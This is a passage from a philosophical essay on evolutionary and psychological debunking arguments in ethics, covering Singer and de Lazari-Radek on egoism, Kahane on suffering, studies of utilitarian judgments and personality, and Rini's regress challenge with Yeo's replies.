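The dispute leads to a dilemma about prudence, in Sidgwick's sense of equal concern for every part of one's own life. Natural selection would do little to favor prudence, because an animal that cared much less about its old age than about the years in which it could raise young would probably leave as many descendants. So someone who gives up a pleasure at thirty to avoid a slightly greater pain at ninety follows a principle that, like universal benevolence, goes beyond what evolution favors.

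If benevolence is immune to debunking for that reason, so is prudence. If we instead distrust prudence because it grew out of an evolved concern for ourselves, we should also distrust benevolence, because it may have grown out of an evolved concern for others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can still say that prudence is more likely than benevolence to have grown out of an evolved concern. In 2016 they claim no more than that, and they call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

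They also use an argument from Derek Parfit that does not depend on evolution. An egoist may tell someone who ignores his own future pains that it makes no difference when a pain occurs, but the egoist must then explain why it should make a difference who feels it. Parfit came to think that this argument has some force but is not decisive, since most of us find it hard to believe that we have no reason to care more about our own well-being.

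Crisp, who once defended both of Sidgwick's principles, now finds egoism easier to doubt. He imagines one planet where rational beings are prepared to sacrifice well-being for no reason at all, and another where they readily give up their own good for others and attach no importance to whose good it is. The first group seems to him less rational. He also suspects that there may be no lasting self, only a series of experiences, which would make it hard to say whose good an egoist should promote. Neither of these reasons for doubting egoism depends on humans having evolved.

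### Is suffering bad?

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that utilitarians would still have a problem even if universal benevolence were immune to debunking. The principle requires us to treat everyone's good equally but does not specify what is good for anyone. If Ann and Ben both have headaches and you have one painkiller, the principle requires you to give equal weight to Ann's good and Ben's. But unless you also believe that headaches are bad for people, you have no reason to give the pill to either of them.

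Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad better than it explains almost any other. Street remarks that an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would not leave many descendants. Step 1 of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument therefore implies that the intuition that pain is bad is unreliable. They anticipated this objection and replied that if every theory of well-being had a debunking explanation, these explanations would give us no reason to prefer one theory to another. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they all admire him because of brainwashing. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than go back to their disagreement.

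Some theories of well-being may escape debunking. Natural selection is unlikely to have favored the view that a good life consists in ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who rejected every belief with an evolutionary explanation might therefore have to maximize contemplation and ignore pain. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer dismissed this theory on the grounds that suffering is *obviously* bad, they would be appealing to intuition in the way Singer has always criticized.

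They could try to protect the belief about pain in several ways, but Kahane argues that each would also protect partiality:

- They could deny that evolution explains the belief. But a tendency to favor yourself only helps you to survive if you also have some idea of what is good for you, so evolution must have selected the two together.
- They could say that reason independently confirms the belief. Many people say the same about their special duties to their children.
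- They could assume that pain is bad, and point out that in making animals avoid it, evolution led us to the truth. A parent could likewise assume that she owes more to her own children, and evolution would then have led her to the truth about that.
- They could give up objectivism. The evolutionary argument would no longer threaten the belief about pain, but it would no longer threaten partiality either. And if moral truth depends on human attitudes, which are mostly partial, universal benevolence becomes very hard to defend.

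Kahane concludes that the argument works against both partiality and the badness of suffering, or against neither. He advises utilitarians to defend their theory on other grounds.

One might object that we don't need evolved intuitions to know that pain is bad, because anyone in agony is directly aware that it is. Kahane replies that being aware of what pain is *like* is different from being aware of its *badness*, and evolution could still explain why we move from the first to the second. Many people will doubt this reply sooner than they doubt that agony is bad. But if they are right to doubt it, deontologists can rely on the same awareness, since they also think that suffering is bad.

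De Lazari-Radek and Singer made a further attempt in 2014, which Jaquet quotes. They argued that pain already motivates us to avoid it, so also *believing* that it is bad gave no evolutionary advantage. By contrast, some people are tempted by incest, and believing that it is wrong helps them resist. Jaquet answers that most people find incest disgusting enough to avoid without any such belief, and that masochists and ascetics show that the feel of pain and pleasure does not always motivate people in the usual way. The belief that pain is bad could also be a by-product of our evolved dislike of pain, in which case step 1 would still count against it.

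Jaquet's own solution is to give different accounts of morality and well-being. Moral truths, such as the principle of universal benevolence, do not depend on anyone's attitudes, but what is good for a person depends on what she likes or wants. On this view, evolution does not undermine the belief that pain is bad for us, because evolution made us dislike pain and that dislike makes pain bad for us. If evolution had made us like pain, pain would have been good for us, and we would have been right to think so.

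This is the best option for a utilitarian who accepts the rest of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument. It suits those who think well-being consists in getting what one wants, and also hedonists who think an experience is pleasant only because we have a favorable attitude to it. It doesn't suit hedonists who think pleasure is a particular feeling that is good for us whatever our attitude. It also solves only half the problem, because it still depends on the claim that universal benevolence has a better origin than partiality, which Crisp disputes.

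The backfiring problem is much less serious for Greene's argument about personal force. That argument does not assume that beliefs are suspect because they evolved, so it gives no reason to doubt that suffering is bad. To use it against utilitarians, a critic would have to find a morally irrelevant factor that affects their judgments too.

### Who gives utilitarian answers?

According to *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), people's willingness to sacrifice one person for several depends heavily on whether those involved are compatriots or foreigners, and relatives or strangers. People are also more willing when they would benefit themselves. Utilitarians think none of this matters in itself, so by the reasoning Greene applies to the intuition about Push, the "utilitarian" answers are somewhat unreliable too. Utilitarians can reply that people who save their compatriots first are not following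 utilitarianism. That is true, but deontologists can likewise reply that people who object to the pole and not to the trapdoor are not following deontology.

Other researchers have asked what sort of person gives these answers. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) asked 208 undergraduates to respond to 14 dilemmas about killing one person to save others, including Push. The students also completed three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathic traits, such as low empathy and thrill-seeking, with statements like "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a mixture of cynicism, emotional detachment and readiness to manipulate people. The third measured how meaningless the students found life.

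Students who scored higher on any of the three traits gave more utilitarian answers. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also shows how strongly each trait predicted the answers after Bartels and Pizarro controlled for gender and the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and then for the other two traits as well.

| | Correlation with utilitarian answers | Allowing for gender and wish to look good | Allowing for the other traits too |
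|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Finding life meaningless | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

These correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.38 means that psychopathic traits statistically account for about 14 percent of the variation in the answers. For Push alone, the correlation was 0.20. The participants were ordinary students, and several earlier studies of psychiatric patients and criminal offenders had found no reliable link between psychopathy and utilitarian answers. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that offenders may have tried to seem normal because they feared their answers would affect how people treated them.

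A person might approve of pushing the man because he cares equally about all six people, or because he does not much mind killing. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, looked for signs of equal concern. Their measures included willingness to give money to people in poor countries, rejection of favoritism toward compatriots, and identification with humanity as a whole. People who gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas did not show more of this concern, and on some measures they showed less. They were also more self-centered and more lenient about clear moral wrongs. Utilitarian answers were still not linked to impartial concern after the researchers controlled for antisocial tendencies.

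*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) therefore introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Five of its nine items measure impartial concern for everyone's good, and four measure willingness to harm some people to help others. Among ordinary people, the two attitudes were independent. People with more empathy showed more impartial concern and less willingness to harm, while people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm. Studies of people who gave a kidney to a stranger fit this pattern. Donors were better than other people at recognizing fear in faces, while psychopaths are worse at it. Giving a kidney to a stranger is extremely impartial, and it seems to come from unusually strong feeling for others.

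Among moral philosophers, by contrast, the two attitudes were closely associated. A natural explanation is that philosophers who accept utilitarianism see that it implies both, whereas a student who would push the man may have no ethical theory. If so, we can learn little from the students about why philosophers are utilitarians.

### Does personality count against a theory?

Bartels and Pizarro objected to psychologists who treat utilitarian answers as correct and all others as mistakes, because by that standard the best moral judges include an unusual number of callous people. They did not claim to have refuted utilitarianism. Their point is embarrassing for the theory, but is it evidence against it?

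To debunk utilitarianism this way, a critic would have to show that callousness leads people to accept it and is a poor guide to moral truth. The studies support a much narrower causal claim, that callous people are less troubled by killing in certain dilemmas. Callousness cannot fully explain even their answers to those dilemmas, because someone who cared about nobody would have no more interest in saving five people than in sparing one. Bartels and Pizarro also cite other studies in which people who reason more deliberately, too, give more utilitarian answers.

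Callousness is not obviously a poor guide. Lacking a feeling can make a person miss something, as color blindness does, but it can also remove a distraction, as when someone with no fear of heights correctly judges that a glass floor is safe. Which of these a callous person resembles when he judges Push depends on whether the ordinary horror of pushing is a good guide there. Deontologists and utilitarians disagree about that, so his personality can't settle their dispute.

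In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt suggests that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and Kant were both exceptionally drawn to systems and rather poor at empathy. He discusses a proposal that Bentham had Asperger's syndrome, and considers the case less clear for Kant. Haidt says explicitly that rejecting their theories for this reason would be an ad hominem error, though people sometimes take his remarks as an attack on both theories. He is explaining why he thinks the theories poorly describe how most people make moral judgments.

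Haidt's suggestion about Bentham and Kant would fail as a debunking argument even if the diagnoses were correct, and diagnosing people who died about two centuries ago is guesswork. A love of systems might lead a philosopher to ignore exceptions, but it might also lead him to notice contradictions that others miss. The diagnoses could at most be higher-order evidence about how well the two men reasoned, and readers can check that reasoning themselves. They also would not help anyone choose between utilitarianism and deontology, since Haidt says much the same about both founders.

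### Can reflection escape the causes?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, like many of their opponents, rely on reason to free moral beliefs from their evolutionary origins. Parfit thought that evolution partly produced our ability to make moral judgments but later ceased to govern it. If he was right, careful reflection might protect ethical theories of every kind from debunking.

Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, explores this idea with a comparison to science. People have folk beliefs about how objects move and which animals are birds, which they pick up without formal instruction and seldom spell out. Scientists make such beliefs explicit, look for gaps and contradictions, and often end up rejecting them. Similarly, someone who thinks it wrong to hurt people for fun, without having any theory in mind, is making a folk moral judgment. A theoretical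 judgment comes from training and deliberate reflection. Scarfone then considers three things that an evolutionary argument might show:

- Only our folk moral judgments are unjustified.
- Both our folk and our theoretical moral judgments are unjustified.
- Our theoretical judgments are unjustified if we infer them *merely* from folk judgments.

Scarfone thinks the first would leave too little of morality, even if a few abstract principles survived. The second faces a dilemma. If evolution discredits everything that evolved abilities produce, it also discredits our ability to tell whether the debunking argument is any good. If it discredits only moral judgment, we need detailed evidence of why moral judgment is special, which nobody has supplied. Scarfone therefore accepts the third.

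A broken speedometer illustrates the point. You can work out your speed from the size of the tires and how fast they are turning, but not by studying the speedometer's readings more carefully. If a tire 25 inches across turns 800 times a minute, the car is doing about 60 miles an hour. You can then check whether the speedometer is of any use.

Scarfone writes about theories of what morality is, but the point applies equally to theories of right and wrong. A deontologist who turns her horror at Push into a principle and a utilitarian who turns the ordinary belief that pain is bad into a theory of value, however mathematical that theory is, are both reading the speedometer. Neither theory is protected from debunking just because it is abstract or systematic. Scarfone suggests that some non-moral ability might play the part of the tires, but gives no example of one that has corrected our moral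 beliefs.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, doubts that anything can protect moral knowledge from debunking. He is responding to William FitzPatrick, who argues that we can learn to recognize what makes acts wrong. On FitzPatrick's view, we believe the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because we have grasped that its cruelty and injustice make it wrong. McKay replies that we need some sense of what counts as a reason before we can reflect on such reasons. If that sense came from evolution, and evolution does not track moral truth, then our reflection starts from dubious premises and its conclusions are dubious too.

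McKay compares us to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data, and who can't be reassured by being told to think about it very carefully. FitzPatrick objects that this assumes our moral beliefs are mostly "garbage". McKay answers that he assumes only that our starting points are probably misleading, and that his doubts about the beliefs we reach by reflection are a conclusion he draws from this. He accepts that those later beliefs might help us correct some of our initial intuitions, but thinks this would only partly free us from evolution's influence.

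McKay's reply is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that reflection makes us independent of our evolved attitudes. But McKay underestimates what we can do with bad data. Suppose your only scale adds two kilograms to everything. It shows 7 for one bag, 9 for another, and 14 for both together. Since 7 and 9 make 16, you can tell that the scale is wrong and work out that the bags really weigh 5 and 7. You have corrected the scale using only its own readings and the assumption that weights add up. If the scale had instead shown everything as 20 percent too heavy, the readings would have been 6, 8.4 and 14.4, which do add up, so you would not have noticed the error.

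Reflection can find moral errors that make our judgments conflict, as when we object to pushing a man off a footbridge with a pole to save five people but accept dropping him through a trapdoor. Errors that affect all our judgments about a subject in the same way are harder to find. If evolution has made us all consistently overrate the importance of our own children, our judgments about them may still fit together, and a deontologist could build a consistent theory on them. A utilitarian could do the same with judgments about suffering that were distorted in a similar way.

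## Does every selective debunking argument start a regress?

A selective debunker still relies on some moral judgments, and these have causes just as the ones she wants to discredit do. Greene's argument about personal force, for example, depends on the judgment that personal force is morally irrelevant, which presumably has a psychological cause too. In 2016 Regina Rini argued that a debunker who challenges her opponents' judgments because of their origins must also defend the origins of her own, and that this demand for justification never ends. Butterfill's lecture slides *Debunking Arguments* quote her claim that "nearly any attempt to debunk a particular moral judgment" because of its psychological cause risks starting such a regress.

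### From Loop to the basis set

Yeo explains the challenge by applying it to an argument based on the order effects that Liao and colleagues found:

1. Intuitions about Loop come from a process that is sensitive to the order of the cases, and learning does not account for the effect.
2. A process that is sensitive to order in this way does not track the moral truth.
3. So intuitions about Loop are not a good guide to whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

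Yeo reads Rini as willing to grant premise 1, although nobody has ruled out learning. She thinks the argument would fail even if the experiments were beyond criticism, because of what supporting premise 2 requires.

According to Rini, we believe premise 2 because we think about acts such as hurting someone for fun or making a false promise, and cannot accept that one of them might be wrong when we read about it first but permissible when we read about it second. The premise is "an abstract generalization" from many such refusals. These refusals are first-order moral judgments, or judgments about the moral properties of particular acts, people or consequences. Rini calls the first-order judgments that a debunker relies on the basis set.

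She thinks the same is true of other debunking arguments, because we can't say that a process fails to track the moral truth without some view of what the moral truth is.

Her analogy is a test of whether a cat can detect spiders. You might put spiders in different places and at different heights, camouflage some of them, add dust balls that look like spiders, and watch what the cat pounces on. If it pounces on a dust ball, you record a mistake, but only because you can tell a dust ball from a spider yourself. If your eyesight were poor enough, you might record the cat's successes as failures. A debunker relies on her own moral judgments as you rely on your eyesight. If anything, the debunker is worse off, since you could pick up a doubtful object and count its legs.

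### How the doubt spreads

Everyone who argues about ethics relies on some unexamined judgments, so a debunker's reliance on a basis set is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if her own conclusion gives her reason to doubt that set. Rini compares this to learning that some of our perceptions are unreliable, which gives us reason to worry about others. A driver who finds she has been misreading road signs at dusk should also doubt the house numbers she reads at dusk, though she has no reason to doubt her sense of smell. Likewise, the debunker has reason to doubt the judgments in her basis set if they are similar enough to the discredited intuitions about Loop.

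A responsible debunker then has to find out what produces the basis set and argue that this process does track the moral truth. Suppose she relied on the judgment that false promises are wrong, and psychologists trace that judgment to a general concern for fairness. To show that the concern is reliable, she could compare the judgments it produces about cheating, theft and favoritism with what is actually right and wrong in those cases. But she would need further moral judgments to decide what is right and wrong there, and these would form another basis set. If they also resemble the intuitions about Loop, she must investigate their origins as well, and so on without end.

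The fairness example is only a guess at how the later steps might go. Yeo says it is hard to tell what a further basis set would contain, because Rini describes these steps abstractly. He also points out that each new set comes under suspicion because it resembles the original target judgments, so the regress continues only if that resemblance holds at every step.

Rini gives a simpler version in an interview with Marshall for *Moral Disturbances*. Suppose someone argues that we should distrust a judgment because it comes from emotion. He has to defend the claim that emotion distorts moral judgment, perhaps by describing situations in which emotional people choose the wrong act. Rini calls his verdicts on these situations "calibrating" judgments, and says it is fair to ask where they come from. If they come from emotion, he should distrust them by his own standard. Otherwise, he needs a reason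 to think their source is better than emotion, and he will have to use moral judgments to defend that claim.

How far the doubt spreads depends partly on facts about the mind. In her article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rini acknowledges that the challenge rests on empirical assumptions about how far the causes of different moral judgments are connected. If one process produced our judgments about trolleys and an unrelated one produced our judgments about promises, a fault in the first would give us little reason to doubt the second. Psychologists do not know enough about these causes to say in general when doubt about one moral judgment should extend to another, so the claim that a regress threatens *nearly any* selective argument is partly a prediction about what they will find.

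### Why can't the debunker just stop?

Most moral arguments end when they reach a judgment that no participant disputes. A debunker might try to end hers by saying that the order of the stories obviously makes no moral difference, and that her opponents think so too. Rini holds that someone who has started debunking is not entitled to stop there. The demand for further checks seems fair, because when her opponents said that it just seems permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, the debunker asked what made it seem so. They can likewise ask what makes it seem to her that order is irrelevant.

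If the debunker keeps answering, she never finishes justifying her premise. In Rini's words, "If the regress does not terminate somewhere, we never reach the debunking conclusion."

This conclusion concerns what a debunker can justify, and it does not imply that intuitions about Loop are reliable. Yeo notes that the regress is a problem for the person who puts forward the argument, and both premises could be true even if that person could never finish defending them. Thomson, who used Loop against the Doctrine of Double Effect, would therefore gain no new evidence for her intuition, though she could rightly say that her critic had not made the case against it.

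Rini still thinks that psychology can be useful in ethics. She asks Marshall to imagine someone whose ideal is to deliberate without emotion, like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*. If neuroscientists showed him that a line of thought he had considered calm was accompanied by extreme activity in emotional parts of the brain, he would have a reason to abandon it. Someone who never shared his ideal could dismiss the finding. Rini concludes that science can help people apply standards they already agree on, but is "pretty much irrelevant" when they disagree about the standards.

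That concession seems to conflict with the example of Loop, because almost everyone agrees that the order of the stories makes no moral difference. If a shared standard is enough, Liao and colleagues seem to have one. Rini's contrast between shared and disputed standards fits the argument about emotion much better, since many philosophers think emotions often help us notice what matters.

The challenge also applies mainly to arguments about whether a judgment tracks the truth. Rini's encyclopedia article describes another way to use psychology, based on the idea that we should be able to justify our moral judgments to other people. Suppose you have been urging your friends to give to a charity, insisting it is the most deserving. Then you learn from a study of color preferences that you respond very strongly to forest green, and you remember that the charity's logo is that color. You now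 have reason to suspect that you confabulated the arguments you gave your friends. You can reach this conclusion without knowing which charity is most deserving, because you and your friends already agree that your taste in colors is not a reason for *them* to donate.

### Sidgwick, Berker and the global debunker

Sidgwick anticipated the challenge in *The Methods of Ethics*. He argued that critics who try to discredit moral judgments by pointing out that they have causes rely on judgments of their own, which also have causes. If having a cause is enough to discredit a judgment, the critics' own judgments are discredited too. According to Rini, Sidgwick aimed this argument at general moral skepticism and left open the possibility of using psychology against particular judgments, perhaps to settle a disagreement, but she denies that this exception works.

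Yeo also names Berker as a forerunner, based on a footnote in Berker's paper on neuroscience. Berker's main objection to Greene already contains the first step of the regress. He argues that Greene needs a judgment about what is morally relevant and that experiments cannot supply it. Rini adds that this judgment is also open to psychological investigation.

She comes close to reversing Sidgwick's view of global debunking. She thinks that one form of it avoids her regress "precisely because it is not selective debunking". Selective debunkers need their basis set to be in good standing after the argument, because they intend to keep relying on it. Global debunkers don't need this, because they can treat any moral belief they borrow as an assumption made for the sake of argument and discard it with the rest.

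A debunker may not have to rely on many moral assumptions. Butterfill's slides quote Darwin's suggestion that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Street's global argument compares two explanations of why humans came to value what they do. One is that our ancestors did better if they could grasp independent evaluative truths. The other is that certain values led them to respond to their circumstances in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Street prefers the second because it is simpler and clearer and explains more of what people value. These are ordinary scientific standards, and we can apply them without deciding whether the women in Darwin's example would be doing wrong.

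Yeo suspects that global arguments are vulnerable too, because every debunking argument assumes something about what morality is like. Yeo seems right about the assumption. Street, for example, has to assume that moral truth is not simply a matter of what helps people reproduce, because if it were, evolution would be an excellent guide to it. But this shows only that a global debunker needs a premise about morality, which she can still give up at the end of the argument.

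Rini's way of escaping the regress does not help anyone defend one ethical theory against another, since it discredits the beliefs behind both. Singer describes separating the moral judgments we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history from those with a rational basis as "the only way to avoid moral skepticism". If Rini is right, debunking cannot achieve this separation, and the argument that escapes her regress leads to the skepticism Singer wants to avoid.

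### Rini's four targets

Yeo lists four selective arguments that Rini challenges. For each one, the last column of the table suggests a premise that the argument needs but that experiments alone could not establish.

| Debunkers | What they try to discredit | A premise they need |
|---|---|---|
| Greene | Characteristically deontological intuitions | Personal force is morally irrelevant |
| Horowitz | Intuitions about rescue dilemmas | It is morally irrelevant whether we think of a harm as a loss or as a missed gain |
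| Liao and colleagues | Intuitions about Loop | The order of the cases is morally irrelevant |
| De Lazari-Radek and Singer | The principle of egoism | What helped our ancestors reproduce is not a guide to what we have reason to do |

The rescue dilemmas come from Warren Quinn. In one, you can save five people from drowning only if you leave a sixth person elsewhere to drown. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people approve of saving the five in the first dilemma but not in the second. Tamara Horowitz argued in 1998 that the difference may come from a general habit of giving losses more weight than missed gains. On her explanation, we see the death of the person on the road as a loss and the death of the sixth person as a missed gain.

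De Lazari-Radek and Singer target a principle, whereas the other three arguments target intuitions about cases, but the steps of the regress are the same. To show that evolution is a poor guide to what we have reason to do, they might point out that natural selection would often favor abandoning a sick stranger, and that we have good reason to help him. That second claim is a moral judgment. It plausibly comes from our concern for others, which Crisp thinks evolution also shaped, so they would have to show that this concern is a better guide than self-interest. If they relied on universal benevolence to show this, they would be assuming the principle they want to defend against egoism.

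*Debunking Arguments* applies the challenge to Singer at a different point, his intuition that one death is a "lesser tragedy" than five. The slides cite Kahane's argument that evolution explains such beliefs and conclude that Singer must use other intuitions to investigate this one. But Singer uses the intuition mainly to argue that we *should* push in Push, and he distrusts the horror of pushing because of its evolutionary origin. The objection is therefore closer to the backfiring problem than to Rini's regress, in which an argument undermines one of its own premises. Singer could give up his intuition about the five deaths and still say that the horror of pushing is unreliable, whereas Greene's argument would fail without the judgment that personal force is irrelevant.

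### Why a whole theory is a harder target

A debunker could avoid the regress if her basis set were sufficiently unlike her targets. Rini replies that the debunkers she discusses attack too many judgments to avoid it this way. She treats the number of target judgments as a rough sign of how similar they are to the basis set, because a larger group is more likely to contain a judgment that resembles the basis set in a relevant way. Even the argument about Loop targets more than that one case. Liao and colleagues tested only a few cases, but Rini sees nothing in their results to indicate that order affects only those.

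Suppose, for illustration, that each target judgment has a 5 percent chance of resembling the basis set closely enough to cast doubt on that set, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one target does so is 5 percent with one target, about 40 percent with ten, and about 92 percent with fifty. In practice the chances would not be independent, and attacking fifty intuitions about pushing people in front of trolleys might be little riskier than attacking one. The risk grows with the variety of the targets, so their number is a useful sign of risk only when more targets bring more variety.

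A debunking argument that targets a single judgment can be quite safe from a regress. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* cites research in which people of various racial backgrounds associated African American faces with negative words more easily than Caucasian faces. Suppose a manager learns that such an association led her to blame a Black employee for a mistake she would have excused in a white one. She can discount her verdict on the premise that race is irrelevant to blame. Learning that this one verdict was biased gives her almost no reason to doubt that premise.

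Because of Königs's scope problem, someone who wants to discredit deontology by taking away its evidence must target a large and varied set of intuitions. But once she targets a group of intuitions, she can no longer use it in her basis set. If she attacks our intuitions about promises, for example, she can't appeal to the wrongness of a false promise to show that some other process is unreliable. She may eventually have little left except judgments about suffering and well-being. Deontologists accept many of those judgments, but they deny that everything else in morality should be tested against them. A debunker who assumed otherwise would be assuming much of what utilitarians are trying to prove.

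Greene still needs a basis set if he accuses deontologists of rationalization. Psychologists can investigate whether someone rationalizes, but Greene also has to show that the feelings behind deontology are a poor guide to right and wrong, and he needs a basis set for that. To dismiss the whole theory this way, he needs one that can discredit deontologists' feelings about promises and punishment as well as their horror at the footbridge case.

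## How has the regress challenge been answered?

In 2020 Yeo argued that a debunker can stop the regress at several points, and that the debunking argument may keep some of its force even if she can't. His example is the order effects in Loop. His answers defend the argument about Loop well, but they are less effective in defending an attack on a whole theory, which needs more controversial premises.

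### Mistakes about the facts

A debunker doesn't need a basis set of moral judgments when a moral belief depends on a belief about some ordinary fact, because she can attack the factual belief instead. In *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?*, O'Neill (2015) applies this approach to sympathy, by which she means the emotional process that picks out who or what is in pain. Suppose you think it wrong to step on a beetle because you feel sorry for it. If sympathy is often wrong about what is in pain, you have less reason to trust your belief.

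O'Neill cites cases of both too little empathy and misplaced empathy. People often feel less empathy for the pain of those outside their own group, and in one study white participants tended to attribute less pain to Black people. Yet people who watched videos of someone treating a robot violently expressed empathy for it, and some soldiers have risked their lives to rescue the robots they used in battle. When experimenters told participants to destroy a robot, one protested, "The robot is innocent," but the participants obeyed.

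The evidence about robots is weaker than it looks, because people can flinch at how a robot is treated without believing that the robot feels pain, just as they cry at films. O'Neill acknowledges that her argument depends on a link between such reactions and beliefs about pain.

Yeo thinks her argument doesn't seem to need a basis set at all. O'Neill is more cautious and says that she makes one "substantial moral assumption" for the sake of argument. She assumes that if sympathy helps us reach true moral beliefs, it does so by picking out things that are in pain. Someone could deny this and say that sympathy is valuable because it makes us gentle, even toward robots. But anyone whose only reason for sparing the beetle was that stepping on it would hurt it is already committed to this assumption, so the debunker can use it without defending it.

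O'Neill suggests similar arguments about how we judge people's intentions, the causes of events, and costs and benefits. Push gives a possible example. If people object to pushing only because they doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley, a critic could set their objections aside without taking any view about killing. This argument would not apply to everyone who objects, since such doubts do not account for the effect of personal force.

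Another way to avoid needing a basis set is to show that a process fails on non-moral questions and infer that it probably fails on moral ones too. Butterfill's argument about fast processes in unfamiliar situations takes this approach. In his lecture notes *Debunking Arguments*, he assumes that Rini's objection succeeds, though he tells his students that refuting her "would be a useful contribution". Yeo calls such arguments contentious, because a process that is unreliable about the paths of moving objects may still be reliable about promises.

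### Is the irrelevance of order a conceptual truth?

The argument about Loop does need a premise about morality, that right and wrong do not depend on the order in which someone reads the cases. Rini thinks we arrive at this premise by generalizing from judgments about particular acts. Yeo replies that it can also seem true as soon as we consider it, because of what we take morality to be. He calls this a conceptual intuition. A related intuition is that the moral facts of a case cannot change unless its non-moral facts change, and reading about Loop second does not change who is on the track or who will die.

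O'Neill holds that if there are moral facts, order and time of day must be irrelevant to them. Even someone who doubts that there are moral facts can accept a conditional premise like this.

To show that a debunker can do without first-order judgments, Yeo redesigns Rini's test of whether a cat can detect spiders. Someone puts a spider in one of two boxes, red and green, and a dust ball in the other. You don't know which box holds the spider, and only the cat can see inside. It always pounces when it thinks it sees a spider, and over many trials it pounces on each box about half the time. Whichever box holds the spider, the cat was right only about half the time. You can conclude that it is bad at detecting spiders without identifying one yourself, as long as you know that nobody swapped the contents.

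A critic might say that you need to recognize spiders to know that they stay where they are. Yeo answers that even very young infants seem to expect objects to persist, so this belief may not be a generalization from experience. He admits that this doesn't settle whether morality works the same way.

The test works so well because the cat chooses the two boxes equally often. If it had chosen the red box in 80 percent of trials and the green box in the rest, it would have been right either 80 or 20 percent of the time, and you would have to look inside the boxes to find out which. Inconsistency limits how reliable a judge can be, but the limit is high if the judge is mostly consistent. Changes in framing seem to leave about 80 percent of moral judgments unchanged. The conceptual premise can therefore show that some verdicts on Loop are wrong, but not that most are.

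In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, Demaree-Cotton raises a further difficulty by arguing that whether an irrelevant influence discredits a belief depends on how the influence works. Where a juror sits, for example, is irrelevant to whether the defendant is guilty. But if jurors in the front row reach different verdicts because they could hear the witnesses better, their seats have helped them judge the case. The argument about Loop therefore has to rule out learning.

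Rini anticipates the appeal to conceptual intuitions. She answers that, as far as our concepts go, moral truth could depend on order, because other kinds of truth may do so. She mentions counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, "If Ann had come to the party, she would have danced" and "If Ann and her boss had both come, she would not have danced" both sound true in that order. If you begin with the claim about Ann and her boss, it sounds odd to add that Ann would have danced if she had come.

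Yeo replies that order may affect only whether such claims *seem* true, and Rini acknowledges a debate about this. He also thinks ethics has more in common with prudence or chess. The order in which you consider chess moves does not affect whether they are good.

He adds that we treat the irrelevance of order differently from ordinary moral generalizations. When people hear about Nozick's experience machine, for example, they usually become less confident that pleasure, and only pleasure, is morally valuable, or at least stop to weigh the cases for and against this claim. But when we find that people judge an act wrong when cases are presented in one order and permissible when they are presented in another, we conclude that somebody has made a mistake, and don't count the finding as possible evidence that order matters.

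That is a real difference, but it may only reflect how much support the principle has. A physicist who hears of a perpetual motion machine will assume it is a fraud, even though the law that rules it out is not a conceptual truth. Yeo's argument doesn't depend on this point, however. The regress starts only if the premise gets its support from judgments that resemble the intuition about Loop. Whether we grasp the premise directly or infer it from judgments about every part of life, very little of its support comes from judgments like the one about Loop.

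Appeals to the concept of morality become less convincing as the premise becomes more specific. O'Neill argues that disgust is a poor guide to morality because it is "sticky", meaning that it spreads easily from one thing to another and is hard to remove. For example, people refuse to drink juice stirred with a sterilized cockroach, and someone who feels disgust at a group of people may come to feel it at the group's traditions and symbols, whatever they are. O'Neill thinks that badness could not spread that easily. But people disagree about how far it spreads, for instance about whether it is wrong to buy goods made with slave labor or to accept a gift from a criminal. Yeo notes that a critic could ask O'Neill to justify her assumption, which could bring the regress back.

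Greene's premise about personal force is even less like a conceptual truth. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a man with a pole than with a trapdoor is not confused about what morality is. This person thinks a non-moral difference between the two killings matters.

### A basis set without the same flaw

Even if Liao and colleagues had to rely on first-order judgments, they could choose some quite unlike the intuition about Loop. Judgments about promises, for example, concern something the agent said earlier and often involve no physical danger. Learning that presentation order affects judgments about Loop therefore gives us little reason to doubt judgments about promises.

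Yeo admits that it is unclear which similarities matter. He cites Huemer's view that emotion and culture distort judgments about cases more than abstract ones. That may be true in general, but judgments about abstract principles can still be distorted. Mihailov (2023) points to evidence that the order of presentation can affect which moral principles philosophers endorse, although a larger follow-up study did not reproduce that effect.

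Yeo also finds an ambiguity in Rini's claim that debunkers have reason to doubt their basis set. Rini may mean that the basis set could have the same flaw as the target judgments, in this case sensitivity to order. Experiments can settle whether it does. Rini says there is "absolutely no evidence" of a moral process that passes its own test, but Yeo cites Wiegmann and colleagues' finding that order does not affect judgments about Push. A debunker could therefore use judgments about Push as her basis set when attacking intuitions about Loop.

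Alternatively, Rini may mean that the basis set could be flawed in some way. Yeo objects that nobody can rule this out, and that we don't expect people to prove themselves free of every possible error before we listen to their arguments. Kumar and May agree that a debunker should provide evidence of actual unreliability, rather than merely raise the possibility of error as a skeptic does.

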